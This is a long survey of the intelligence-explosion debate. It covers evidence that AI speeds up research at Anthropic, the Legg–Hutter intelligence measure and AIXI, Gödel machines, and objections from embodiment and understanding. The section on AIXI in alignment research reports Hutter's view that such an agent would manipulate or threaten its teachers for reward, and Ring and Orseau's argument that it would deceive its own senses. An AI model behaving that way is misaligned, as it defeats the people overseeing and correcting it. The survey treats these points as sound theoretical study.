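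In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's findings to estimate that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. This fits METR's figures, since 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 is about 0.7. The estimate is an inference from METR's report, not a separate measurement.

A speed-up of 1.7 in overall progress is much larger than a speed-up of 1.7 in the work of each researcher. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why in three steps:

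1. Models improve through better software and through more computing power for training. If each used to provide half of the growth, and only software progress speeds up, it must triple to double the total. Cotra allows for uncertainty and uses two to three times.
2. Software progress itself depends on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. If both matter equally and progress is proportional to the square root of each, doubling it through work alone takes four times the work, and tripling it takes nine times.
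3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more work still, perhaps ten times the original amount.

| What the figure measures | Estimated speed-up | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in benchmark scores, from all causes | 1.9 | METR |
| Overall progress, from AI alone | 1.7 | Lifland and colleagues |
| Software progress needed to double overall progress | 2 to 3 | Cotra |
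| Researchers' work needed to double overall progress | 4 to 9, perhaps 10 | Cotra |
| Researchers' work, as Anthropic's staff informally report it | about 12 | Cotra |

Cotra's calculation agrees with the staff reports, which is encouraging. But the calculation could easily have come out half or twice as large, and Lifland and colleagues warn that self-reports may be too optimistic.

Cotra's square-root formula also assumes that enough additional work can always make up for a shortage of computing power. If experiments are a strict bottleneck, a hundred times as much work might achieve little more than ten times as much. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data from four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. Researchers' work could readily replace computing power in one version of their model, but not in another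 that accounted for the need for experiments to grow along with the largest models. They could not tell from the data which version was right. METR's more recent evidence favours the first, more optimistic version for now. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

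The findings at Anthropic are hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's "fizzle", in which additional artificial researchers achieve almost nothing, but they do not establish the proportionality thesis. Thorstad's complaint about Turing applies here too, because the findings cover only one year at one company. People still did part of the research, and the company's computing power was also growing. As the exponents of 0.9 and 1.1 illustrate, a short period of fast growth can look much the same whether or not an explosion follows.

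Lifland and colleagues now expect that in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company will be better off with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. This forecast does not depend on the thesis, since they get a date of July or September 2027 even if progress merely continues at its recent pace. The date varies with whether they allow for uncertainty about the model's parameters. Later developments depend much more on the thesis. One model they use has superintelligence arriving in about a year, but only on the assumption that software improvements alone can sustain an explosion.

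Their forecasts have changed quickly. The same group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) had moved the date for fully automated programming three to five years later, largely because the group expected AI to speed up research less. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) extrapolated from how much faster AI makes software engineers, a narrower quantity than overall progress, and moved the dates only slightly. Even the most aggressive version of their model then gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by 1.7 times or more by November.

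## Could superintelligence be defined mathematically?

Thorstad asked people who predict an intelligence explosion to say what they are measuring. A few theorists had already tried to answer mathematically, by defining the most intelligent agent possible and comparing other systems with it. Marcus Hutter described such an agent in 2000. In 2007 he and Shane Legg, his doctoral student and later a co-founder of DeepMind, used the same ideas to define a scale of intelligence.

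### Solomonoff induction

Hutter's agent starts with no knowledge of its surroundings and has to learn about them. Hutter based this learning on a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, two decades before Solomonoff's model of a growing research community.

Most people expect the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 to continue with 10. Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for $k = 1$ to $4$, and then gives 58. People prefer 10 because the rule behind it is simpler. They are applying Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

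Solomonoff made the principle exact by treating each explanation as a program that prints the data. A program of $\ell$ bits gets the weight $2^{-\ell}$, so every extra bit halves it. If the program for the even numbers had 20 bits and the program for the longer formula had 50, the first would get about a billion times the weight of the second. To predict the next symbol, we take all the programs whose output matches the data so far, add up the weights of those that print each possible symbol next, and choose the symbol with the largest total.

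This method learns quickly. It makes at most $L$ mistakes when predicting a sequence of 0s and 1s that some program of $L$ bits prints. The weights of all programs add up to at most 1, provided that no program is the beginning of another. Each time the method predicts wrongly, programs with at least half of the remaining weight have also predicted wrongly, and they are eliminated. The correct program is never eliminated, and its weight is $2^{-L}$, so the remaining weight can be halved at most $L$ times.

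No program can carry out the method exactly, because some of the competing programs run forever without printing another symbol, and identifying them would require solving the halting problem.

### AIXI

An agent also has to choose actions, which affect what it sees next. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Hutter combined Solomonoff's method with decision theory. He later named the resulting agent AIXI and developed the theory in a 2005 book.

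The agent and its environment take turns. In cycle $k$ the agent chooses an action $a_k$, then receives an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, and a reward $r_k$, which is a number. In chess the reward might be +1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 at all other times. The agent lives for $m$ cycles. Let $x_i$ stand for everything it receives in cycle $i$ (both $o_i$ and $r_i$), and let $a_{1:m}$ and $x_{1:m}$ stand for the whole series from the first cycle to the last. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its rule for choosing an action in one line, which in this notation is:

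$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{x_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{x_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{x_m} \Big(\sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i\Big) \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,x_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

It is easiest to read from right to left:

- $q$ is a program that describes a possible environment, and $U$ is the universal Turing machine that runs it. Given the agent's actions, $q$ prints observations and rewards. The last sum adds up the weights $2^{-\ell(q)}$ of all the programs that reproduce everything the agent has seen so far, followed by one particular future.
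- $\sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i$ is the total reward the agent would receive in that future.
- Each $\sum_{x}$ runs over everything the agent might see in one cycle. Together these sums average the total reward over possible futures, with likelier futures counting for more.
- Each $\max$ assumes that the agent will choose the best action available in that later cycle, given what it has seen by then.
- $\arg\max$ picks the action that now leads to the highest average.

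Hutter argued in 2000 that AIXI was "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". AIXI is not given the rules of its environment. It learns them by acting and discarding the programs that wrongly predict what happens. It tries an unfamiliar action only if it expects the knowledge to bring more reward later.

### A score for every agent

After collecting more than seventy definitions of intelligence, Legg and Hutter settled on the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They expressed it as

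$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $\mu$ is an environment. $E$ contains every environment that a program can simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\mu$, so simple environments count for more.

Suppose there are only three environments. In each, the agent presses button A or button B once per round, and a full prize in round $k$ is worth $2^{-k}$. The first environment pays a full prize whenever the agent presses A. The second pays one whenever the agent presses a different button from last time. The third models a playground slide. The agent can press A to rest at the bottom, which pays a sixteenth of a prize, or B to climb, which pays nothing. In the round after a climb, it slides down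 and wins a full prize whichever button it presses. Legg and Hutter describe the second and third environments, and the description lengths below are assumptions. One agent always presses A, and the other alternates, starting with A.

| Environment | Assumed length $K$ | Weight $2^{-K}$ | Reward, always A | Reward, alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press A | 3 | 1/8 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Switch buttons | 5 | 1/32 | 0 | 1/2 |
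| Slide | 8 | 1/256 | 1/16 | 19/96 |
| Score $\Upsilon$ | | | 0.125 | 0.100 |

The alternating agent earns more in two of the three environments but scores lower overall, because the simplest environment has the most weight. The full measure also favors simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments need more than 100 bits to describe, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those that need 100 or fewer.

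Legg and Hutter argue that the measure ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that learns which actions bring rewards scores higher than one that acts at random, and one that also remembers more or plans further ahead scores higher still. Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess. They do not know how well people would score, but suggest that some machine-learning programs might not be far behind, since much of the human brain specialises in information from human senses.

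AIXI has the highest possible score because it maximises average reward using the same weights as the measure. Jan Leike points out in his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), that this makes the score less impressive.

The weights also protect the measure from an objection based on the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that all methods do equally well when averaged equally over all problems. The computer scientist Bruce Edmonds concluded from this that universal intelligence was impossible. Legg and Hutter replied that their measure does not weight all problems equally. This is correct, but it means that whether the ranking of agents is right depends on whether the weights are right.

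### Whose description lengths?

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Suppose another machine swapped the first two lengths in the table, so that "switch buttons" took 3 bits and "press A" took 5. The agent that always presses A would then score about 0.03 and the alternating agent about 0.08, reversing their ranking.

The choice of machine matters little for prediction. If one machine can run another's programs with a 300-bit interpreter, each program becomes at most 300 bits longer, and the limit on the number of mistakes rises by at most 300. But 300 bits can change an environment's weight in the intelligence measure by a factor of $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$.

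Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that a bad reference machine can also ruin AIXI's behaviour. For example, the machine may give most of the weight to an environment in which departing from a fixed routine ends all future reward. As long as the routine earns something, AIXI sticks to it and never discovers that the danger is imaginary. A predictor does not have this problem, because it sees the next symbol whatever it predicts. Leike and Hutter concluded that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is "a relative theory".

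This is a serious objection, and Hutter, who had called the measure objective three years earlier, helped to prove it. Thompson sampling, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions, partly remedies AIXI's behaviour. The agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the real one. This makes the agent explore, but its score still depends just as much on the reference machine.

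One could require a "natural" reference machine, but would then have to define "natural". Others doubt that simplicity is the right basis. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

### Does it matter that AIXI is incomputable?

Nobody can run AIXI or calculate an agent's exact score, since both depend on finding the shortest program that describes something, and no program can do this in every case. Legg and Hutter defended their definition by comparing it with the definition of a random sequence, which mathematicians define as one without any regularity even though no set of tests can detect every regularity. This is a good defence of the definition, but it doesn't show how to measure intelligence. Legg and Veness therefore worked on a practical test that estimates the score,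 in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter also constructs AIXI*tl*, a version of AIXI that can run. He shows that it is more intelligent, in a technical sense, than any other agent limited to programs of $l$ bits and $t$ steps per cycle, but it needs about $t \cdot 2^l$ steps per cycle itself. For programs of only 100 bits, that is about $10^{30}$ times as many steps as the other agents are allowed. A later approximation, MC-AIXI-CTW, samples possible futures and considers a much smaller class of environments. It learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a version of Pacman without being given the rules.

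These programs did not lead to today's AI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Legg and Hutter, says that Hutter's theory has arguably not been the main driver of modern developments. The paper does connect the theory to language models, because training a large model to predict text can be viewed as a limited approximation to Solomonoff's method. It says the arguments that this could lead to superintelligence are neither complete nor conclusive.

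Genewein and colleagues also use the Legg–Hutter score only as an informal guide. To set a threshold for superintelligence, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spending ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. A superintelligence would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. This threshold is much easier to picture than a value of $\Upsilon$, but it is not a mathematical definition.

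### Powerful predictors cannot be simple

AIXI fits on one line, but Legg (2006) proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that there is no equally short theory that a computer could use, even for predictors with unlimited time and data. He counted a predictor as successful on a sequence of 0s and 1s if it eventually stops making mistakes.

For any predictor, we can build a sequence that defeats it by making each symbol the opposite of what it predicts. The program for this sequence consists of the predictor and a few extra instructions, so it is hardly longer than the predictor. A predictor of $n$ bits therefore fails on some sequence with a program of about $n$ bits. A predictor needs about $n$ bits to succeed on every sequence with a program of up to $n$ bits.

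Legg then showed that mathematicians cannot discover the most powerful predictors by proof. Suppose a program searches all proofs in a consistent formal system for one that a particular predictor succeeds on every sequence of complexity up to some large number $n$, and prints the predictor if it finds such a proof. The program is short, because writing down $n$ takes about $\log_2 n$ bits and the rest has a fixed length. If the search succeeded, the program would be a short description of the predictor, but predictors this powerful have no short description. So for large enough $n$ the search never succeeds, although such predictors exist. Legg estimated that the limit is around $n = 1{,}000$, which is equivalent to 125 characters of ordinary text.

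Legg concluded that the same limits apply to agents that learn from rewards, and that developing very general methods must at some point become mainly experimental. Deep learning did develop largely by experiment, which fits his conclusion but is not evidence that his theorem influenced it.

The theorem is a weak objection to superintelligence. Legg also proved that a single short predictor learns every sequence whose $n$th symbol some program can reach in fewer than $2^n$ steps. The sequences that require complex predictors are therefore so slow to compute that nobody is likely to meet one. (The short predictor is itself far too slow to use, so the practical difficulty is to predict quickly.)

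### The Gödel machine

Hutter's agents follow a fixed rule. Jürgen Schmidhuber wanted a machine that could rewrite all of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes one that works as follows:

1. The machine starts with an ordinary program for acting in its environment and a second program that searches for proofs.
2. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, what it knows about the environment, and the total reward it should maximise.
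3. The proof searcher produces candidate rewrites. For each, it looks for a proof that making the change now leads to higher expected reward than leaving the code as it is.
4. If it finds a proof, the machine makes the change, which may replace the proof searcher too.

If the machine leaves its code unchanged, it keeps searching for a better rewrite. A proof that it should switch now therefore also shows that it should not wait for another rewrite. This is why Schmidhuber calls each change globally optimal, relative to the machine's axioms and resources.

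Gödel's theorem implies that some useful changes will have no proof. A Gödel machine has to ignore these, as well as changes whose proofs it cannot find in time. The first limitation did not worry Schmidhuber, because he thought people could not do much without a proof either. That seems wrong, since engineers often adopt a change because it worked in tests. The machine can use probabilities, but it still has to prove from its axioms that the expected reward will be higher.

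In the 2012 symposium, Schmidhuber described Gödel machines as being well on the way to an intelligence explosion. Chalmers replied that he was "given pause" because their implementation lagged so far behind the theory. He said he lacked the expertise for a full assessment, but advised caution when AI researchers make bold claims about their own frameworks. He also asked for evidence that a suitable version was likely to be practical within a century.

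His caution was reasonable. AI systems now speed up AI research, as METR found at Anthropic, but the researchers there judge changes by experiment. AI has also become very good at finding formal proofs, which removes part of the difficulty of building a Gödel machine, but the machine would still need axioms that describe the world accurately enough to prove that a change will be an improvement. Alignment researchers later studied the related problem of how a machine could trust its successors on the basis of proof.

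### Can intelligence explode?

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, his contribution to the symposium, Hutter (2012) uses his theory to examine what an intelligence explosion would consist of. He imagines a society of software minds running on ever faster computers, and calls the minds "insiders" and ordinary humans "outsiders".

If the computers speed up the minds and their virtual world equally, the insiders notice no change within that world and only see the outside world slow down. If the computers instead run more minds at the same speed, no individual becomes much more intelligent, although the society as a whole might.

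Outsiders would see different things depending on how the computers grow. If a fixed amount of matter computes ever more efficiently, people could at first record what happens and replay it in slow motion. Later they would see only something like noise, because perfectly compressed information looks random to anyone who cannot decode it. If the computers spread outwards, they would compete with people for resources, and people might have to flee. Hutter argued that in either case, computing speed might explode without anyone experiencing an intelligence explosion.

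Chalmers thought that both groups would notice more than this. Some processes in the insiders' world would probably not speed up, so the insiders could compare themselves with those. Better algorithms would also visibly change what the minds could do. This is a good reply, since Hutter's conclusion about insiders depends on a perfectly even speed-up, and he admitted that his scenarios were caricatures.

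The Legg–Hutter measure leaves out speed, one of the main ways machines might surpass people, because it counts cycles, not the time each one takes. Chalmers's imagined machine that repeats the Manhattan Project in a second would score no higher than one that took five years. Yudkowsky's speed explosion would not raise $\Upsilon$, though it could transform the world.

The measure also has a maximum, AIXI's score, which might seem to rule out an intelligence explosion. Hutter compared this with games. Anyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, after which they can't improve. Perfect play also exists in chess, but it requires so much computation that programs only get closer to it. He noted that replacing a score $I$, whose maximum is 1, with $1/(1-I)$ turns a bounded scale into an unbounded one. If a program's score approaches 1 on a particular date, the new number goes to infinity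 on that date, but the change of scale doesn't make the program play any better.

On the original scale, Chalmers's proportionality thesis must eventually fail. If people scored half as much as AIXI, machines could make seven successive gains of 10% but not an eighth. Superintelligence could still be possible, because a small difference in score may have large effects. Hutter's example was sports in which a fraction of a second decides who wins. He doubted that people are already close to the maximum but could not rule it out, and no one has a reliable way to check. He predicted that a technological explosion might happen this century, and that it would certainly involve speed but not necessarily intelligence.

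### AIXI in alignment research

Hutter expected competition for computing power to make software minds more like AIXI, so he asked how a society of such agents would behave. He thought AIXI would probably manipulate or threaten its teachers to get more reward. But he thought it probably wouldn't tamper with its own reward system, the machine equivalent of taking drugs, because an early death would deprive it of later rewards. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had argued that an agent of this kind would deceive its own senses if it could do so safely. Hutter wrote in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* that researchers must study some of these questions before anyone releases a robot with an AIXI brain into society.

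Several people who worked on such problems started from his theory. Leike, who wrote his thesis on AIXI and related agents, later led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic. Orseau, now at Google DeepMind, is a co-author of *From AGI to ASI*, as are Legg and Hutter. Genewein and colleagues write that AIXI's limitations, such as its separation from the environment it reasons about, motivated other theories of ideal reasoning. Two of the theories they cite come from the alignment researchers Benja Fallenstein and Scott Garrabrant and their colleagues.

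Work on AIXI continues. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces AIXI's reward with a goal the user can specify, partly for alignment reasons. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) builds on Self-AIXI, a variant that predicts its own actions, and relates it to "empowerment", a measure of how much control an agent has over its environment. The paper thanks members of the AI safety community for feedback.

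## Does intelligence need a body, a culture or real understanding?

Hutter's formula defines an agent by its inputs and outputs, regardless of what the agent is made of, how it was brought up or whether it understands anything. Three of the sceptics in the 2012 symposium thought such a view left out something essential. For the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen it was the body, for the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield it was understanding, and for the psychiatrist Chris Nunn it was culture.

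### Heylighen's objection and the global brain

Heylighen argued that intelligence cannot arise in a closed system, like a brain kept alive in a vat. He held that people think through a constant, detailed exchange between their senses, their movements and the things around them. A cricketer, for example, can catch a high ball without calculating where it will land, by running so that the ball stays at a constant angle in her view. Awret reports that Heylighen regarded the brain as inseparable from its immediate environment, and that he didn't think anyone could simulate senses that evolution had refined over hundreds of millions of years.

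Chalmers had discussed keeping early AI systems inside a simulated world so that they could not affect the real one. Heylighen thought this would greatly reduce what the systems could do. If he is right, confinement cannot make a superintelligence safe, because a confined system would not become superintelligent.

Heylighen expected superhuman intelligence to emerge from a self-organising network of people, computers and other technologies, which he called the "global brain". Vinge had described a similar route in 1993. In a 2008 special report in *IEEE Spectrum*, he added that this route would leave the most room for argument about whether the singularity had happened. It would probably also be slower than Good's chain of machines, since the people in the network would not get any faster. When Hanson suggested that culture and rising IQ scores could on their own lead to superintelligence,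 Chalmers answered that they were too slow. IQ scores had been rising by three points a decade, which would add only 90 points in 300 years.

Chalmers made his usual reply to Heylighen, that designers can give an AI a real or simulated body and society. Heylighen also suggested that a lack of values would slow an intelligence explosion. His only reason was that values require a rich environment, and Chalmers answered that an AI could have one.

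This is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI is impossible without a body. It is weaker against Heylighen's doubts about simulated senses, which Chalmers did not address in detail. However, a robot with real cameras and microphones would not need simulated senses.

### Dreyfus and Brooks

Dreyfus had long argued that only beings with bodies can have skills such as recognising patterns, and in 2012 he applied his criticism to the singularity. He accused AI researchers of the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel for assuming that an early success is the first step towards a goal, although an unforeseen obstacle might make the last step impossible. Bishop, in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, gives the example of a monkey that gets a little nearer to the moon by climbing a tree but will never reach it that way. Dreyfus also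 thought that the hope of living on as digital information was essentially religious, and he recommended accepting that people have bodies and die.

Forecasters who extrapolate from a few successes may commit this fallacy, but it only shows that early progress does not guarantee success. The Wright brothers' first powered flight in 1903 covered less than 40 metres, and sixteen years later an aeroplane crossed the Atlantic non-stop. Dreyfus needed his older argument about bodies and skills to show that AI research is more like the monkey than the aeroplane.

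Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, accepted part of that argument. His early work on insect-like robots had convinced him that AI systems should have bodies, and his laboratory went on to build humanoid robots. In *Flesh and Machines*, Brooks (2002) agreed with Dreyfus that the way people act depends closely on their bodies. But he thought Dreyfus was wrong to claim that machines could never make judgements, recognise context or perceive subtle differences. Dreyfus's only evidence was that AI researchers had not yet managed it, and by 2002 machines could do many of the things he had called impossible in principle.

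Brooks also suggested that people resist the idea of intelligent machines because they want to be special, as they once resisted Copernicus and Darwin. This may be true of some critics, but it does not show they are wrong.

His own view was that people are machines built from biomolecules, so engineers could in principle build others with the same abilities. He nevertheless doubted that there would be a sudden explosion. In the *IEEE Spectrum* report, he called the singularity "a period, not an event" and strongly suspected that truly intelligent machines would not arrive before 2030. He expected people to add the new technology to their own brains and bodies, and so to stay a step ahead. He also listed four abilities that any general intelligence would need:

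- the object recognition of a two-year-old
- the language of a four-year-old
- the manual dexterity of a six-year-old
- the social understanding of an eight-year-old

Brooks thought that building a machine with all four might take ten years or a hundred.

### Does the physical world limit the speed?

A critic can accept that machines will have bodies but argue that those bodies will slow them down. Jeff Hawkins, who founded a company that models AI on the human brain, took a similar position in the same report. He expected machines to become more intelligent than people, perhaps quickly, but he ruled out runaway growth, partly because intelligence depends largely on experience and training. Faster processors let a machine think faster, but they don't speed up physical events it might learn from, such as a cup falling or a cell dividing.

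Chalmers's reply does not address this. He allowed an extra century for bodies and surroundings, but only for building the first human-level AI. He expected later generations to follow within decades, partly because they would run on much faster hardware. Faster hardware helps less if each generation also has to wait for things to happen in the physical world.

Yudkowsky's 1996 schedule shows how much difference the waiting could make. In it, each doubling of speed takes two years of thought, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Suppose instead that six months of the first two years are spent on physical work, such as making and testing chips, and that this work always takes six months.

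| Doublings of speed | Years needed, thought only | Years needed, with six months of physical work each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 13.0 |

With the physical work included, speed settles into doubling about every six months instead of reaching infinity on a particular date. The machines still become a thousand times faster in eight years. The objection therefore works against a literal speed explosion, but not against Chalmers, who allowed decades.

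The six months are only an assumption, and the true delay depends on what the machines are trying to improve. They can test a better training method for software on existing computers, but a new chip needs a factory. A thousand robots can gather a thousand days of experience in one day, but they still need a year to find out whether a material lasts a year.

### What machines have learned without bodies

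Before language models, AI researchers who thought a machine didn't need a body had to explain how it would learn ordinary facts, such as that water runs downhill. *Post-Embodied AI*, an essay on Ben Goertzel's website, describes a proposal to write down all the common-sense facts that people learn through their bodies and give them to the machine. Doug Lenat's Cyc project tried to do this. Dreyfus thought such projects were hopeless, and he was right that they would not produce general intelligence.

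Language models acquired their common sense differently, mostly by learning to predict text. By late 2026, systems trained mainly on text, images and code could converse fluently and write software, and one of them, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis with a mathematician's guidance. None had a childhood or learned to walk. They are strong evidence that a machine can surpass people at mathematics, or use language well, without a body of its own.

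Heylighen could reply that these systems are not closed. They learned from text written by people with bodies, who described what they had seen and done, so they have a second-hand connection to the world. This is a fair defence of his general point, but he would have to give up the claim that each intelligent system needs its own rich exchange with its surroundings. The use of this text also suggests that culture was easier to build in than Chalmers expected, because people had already recorded so much of their society that nobody had to simulate one. Awret summarises Nunn as saying that information always depends on context, but much of that context is recorded too.

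Brooks's four abilities show where the objection still has force. AI systems can now name far more objects than a two-year-old can, and they use language far better than a four-year-old. In written conversation, they often show at least the social understanding of an eight-year-old, although it is harder to judge how they would manage in person.

Dexterity is much further behind. A six-year-old can button a coat or find a coin in a pocket by touch, in a house she has never visited. Robots can do some such tasks in demonstrations, but not reliably in unfamiliar places. One likely reason is that the internet contains trillions of words but hardly any record of what fingers feel. More researchers now work on the problem, and Brooks remarks in *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence* that the term "Embodied AI" has become fashionable.

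Poor dexterity limits what AI can do alone, but people can do the physical work for it, as when a laboratory technician carries out an experiment that an AI designed. This arrangement looks a little like Heylighen's global brain, and it would keep some of the delays that he and Hawkins had in mind.

### Meaning and consciousness

Searle first argued in 1980 that a machine could do everything right and still understand nothing. He imagines sitting in a room with a book of rules for handling Chinese characters, though he knows no Chinese. People outside send in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to send back answers so good that they think a Chinese speaker is inside. He has done everything that a computer running those rules as a program would do, yet he has not understood a word. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

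The usual reply is that Searle is only part of the system, and the whole system might understand Chinese even if he does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, work outdoors and still not understand Chinese. Our intuition about this case may be unreliable, though, because the rules would be enormous. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers needs roughly that many multiplications to produce one word. At one multiplication a second, Searle would need about 3,000 years per word.

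Whichever side is right, the thought experiment assumes the answers are perfect, so it gives no reason to expect a machine to fail at anything. Chalmers recognised this when he defined intelligence by behaviour.

Greenfield did expect a difference in ability, because she thought values, understanding and wisdom require consciousness. She accepted that one could imagine replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with artificial parts, but called the idea meaningless in practice. Chalmers replied that his argument still works if "intelligence" means understanding. People could emulate a brain that understands, extend the method to get a system that understands more, and so on. This reply depends on the assumption that an emulated brain would understand, which Searle denies. It works better against Greenfield, because if understanding affects what people can do, an emulation that can do everything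 they can must have understanding or something just as useful.

Bishop, a computer scientist at Goldsmiths in London, combines Searle's objection with Penrose's argument and one of his own, which he calls "Dancing with Pixies". It runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a robot is conscious because it runs a certain program. On a particular occasion, with a particular input, the program passes through a fixed series of states, such as A, B, C.
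2. A rock also passes through a series of physical states, which never exactly repeats. Call three of them 1, 2 and 3.
3. We can decide that 1 stands for A, 2 for B and 3 for C. Under this reading, the rock has passed through the same states as the program.
4. If passing through those states made the robot conscious, the rock was conscious too, and so is everything else.
5. This is absurd, so running a program does not make anything conscious.

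Critics, including Chalmers, object to step 3. If the robot had received a different input, its program would have gone through different states in an orderly way. This isn't true of the rock, because we chose how to interpret its states after the event. Bishop's argument therefore also needs the claim that what would have happened with a different input doesn't matter.

Bishop infers a "humanity gap" from these arguments. He predicts that a person working with an AI will always be more powerful than the same AI alone. Neither Searle's argument nor the one about rocks supports this, since a machine could perform perfectly even if both were right. Penrose's argument would support it, but only if people can recognise truths that no program can prove. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis together in November 2026, as Bishop would have expected, but Claude was far ahead of Alpöge by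 the end.

He also argues that a machine without understanding has no goals of its own, and so no reason to subjugate anyone. He still worries about what he calls "artificial stupidity". His example is from 2011, when two pricing programs on Amazon kept raising their prices in response to each other until a book about flies cost $23,698,655.93. This example makes his reassurance less convincing. If programs that understand nothing can do absurd things in pursuit of the goals people gave them, much more capable programs could do so too.

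Chalmers's suggestion that designers could add a body would not satisfy Bishop. He thinks connecting a program to a robot achieves nothing, and he and Slawomir Nasuto argue that even living cells are not enough. They discuss robots controlled by cultured neurons, and animals whose movements an experimenter controls by stimulating their brains. In both cases the experimenter decides how sensing leads to movement, so the movements do not serve the cells' needs. Bishop thinks real understanding requires a connection between body and world that starts from those needs. This is a much more demanding idea of embodiment than Brooks's, and no ordinary robot meets it.

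### Must a general intelligence be alive?

The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger developed this more demanding idea after large language models arrived. Jaeger (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that superintelligence is "an unrealistic myth" because programs differ from living things in three ways.

Living things make themselves. A cell's metabolism produces proteins and fats, some of these form a membrane, and the membrane maintains the chemical conditions the proteins need to fold and work. Jaeger concludes that every organism has a goal nobody gave it, to stay alive, whereas a program's goals always come from someone else.

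In a living thing, the "software" also builds the "hardware", since a cell's genes encode the enzymes that read them. In a Turing machine, the symbols on the tape never build the head that reads them, and engineers design computers to keep programs as separate as possible from the machines that run them.

Finally, organisms live in what Jaeger calls a large world, where most problems are badly defined. Solving a problem by searching through possibilities requires knowing which facts are relevant, but finding that out is another problem that needs another search, and so on forever. Jaeger thinks programs never face this difficulty because their designers have already defined everything in their small worlds, and that programs could not overcome it if they did face it.

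Yet Jaeger himself says that even a bacterium overcomes it, because evolution has given bacteria mechanisms that distinguish food from poison. If evolution can supply such mechanisms, training might too, and Jaeger does not show why it couldn't.

Jaeger's conclusion also depends on how he defines general intelligence. He lists seven features and argues that only reasoning, problem-solving and learning can be formalised. The other four include common sense, coping with ambiguity and setting one's own goals. Good's definition of a superintelligent machine requires only that it far surpass people at intellectual activities, regardless of who chose its goals. Jaeger accepts that programs may do better than people at many well-defined tasks, including long mathematical proofs, so the recent proofs do not refute him. His claims about ambiguity are easier to test. He wrote that a purely formal system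 contains no double meanings, but chatbots now explain puns and respond to vague requests with clarifying questions.

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reached a similar conclusion from mathematics in their 2023 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their argument, which in outline is:

1. The human brain is a complex system, one whose behaviour depends on its long history and does not settle into stable averages.
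2. The only way to build a machine with human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.
3. To emulate a system, one needs a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Such models of complex systems are mathematically impossible, because any approximation soon departs from reality.
5. Human-level AI is therefore impossible, and so is superintelligence.

Rapaport replies that step 4 confuses the claim that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems in this way with the stronger claim that nobody ever could. Landgrebe and Smith compare their result to the unsolvability of the halting problem, but they offer no comparable proof. They rely partly on the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to support the stronger claim. One of the books they cite on complex systems even describes such systems as algorithmic.

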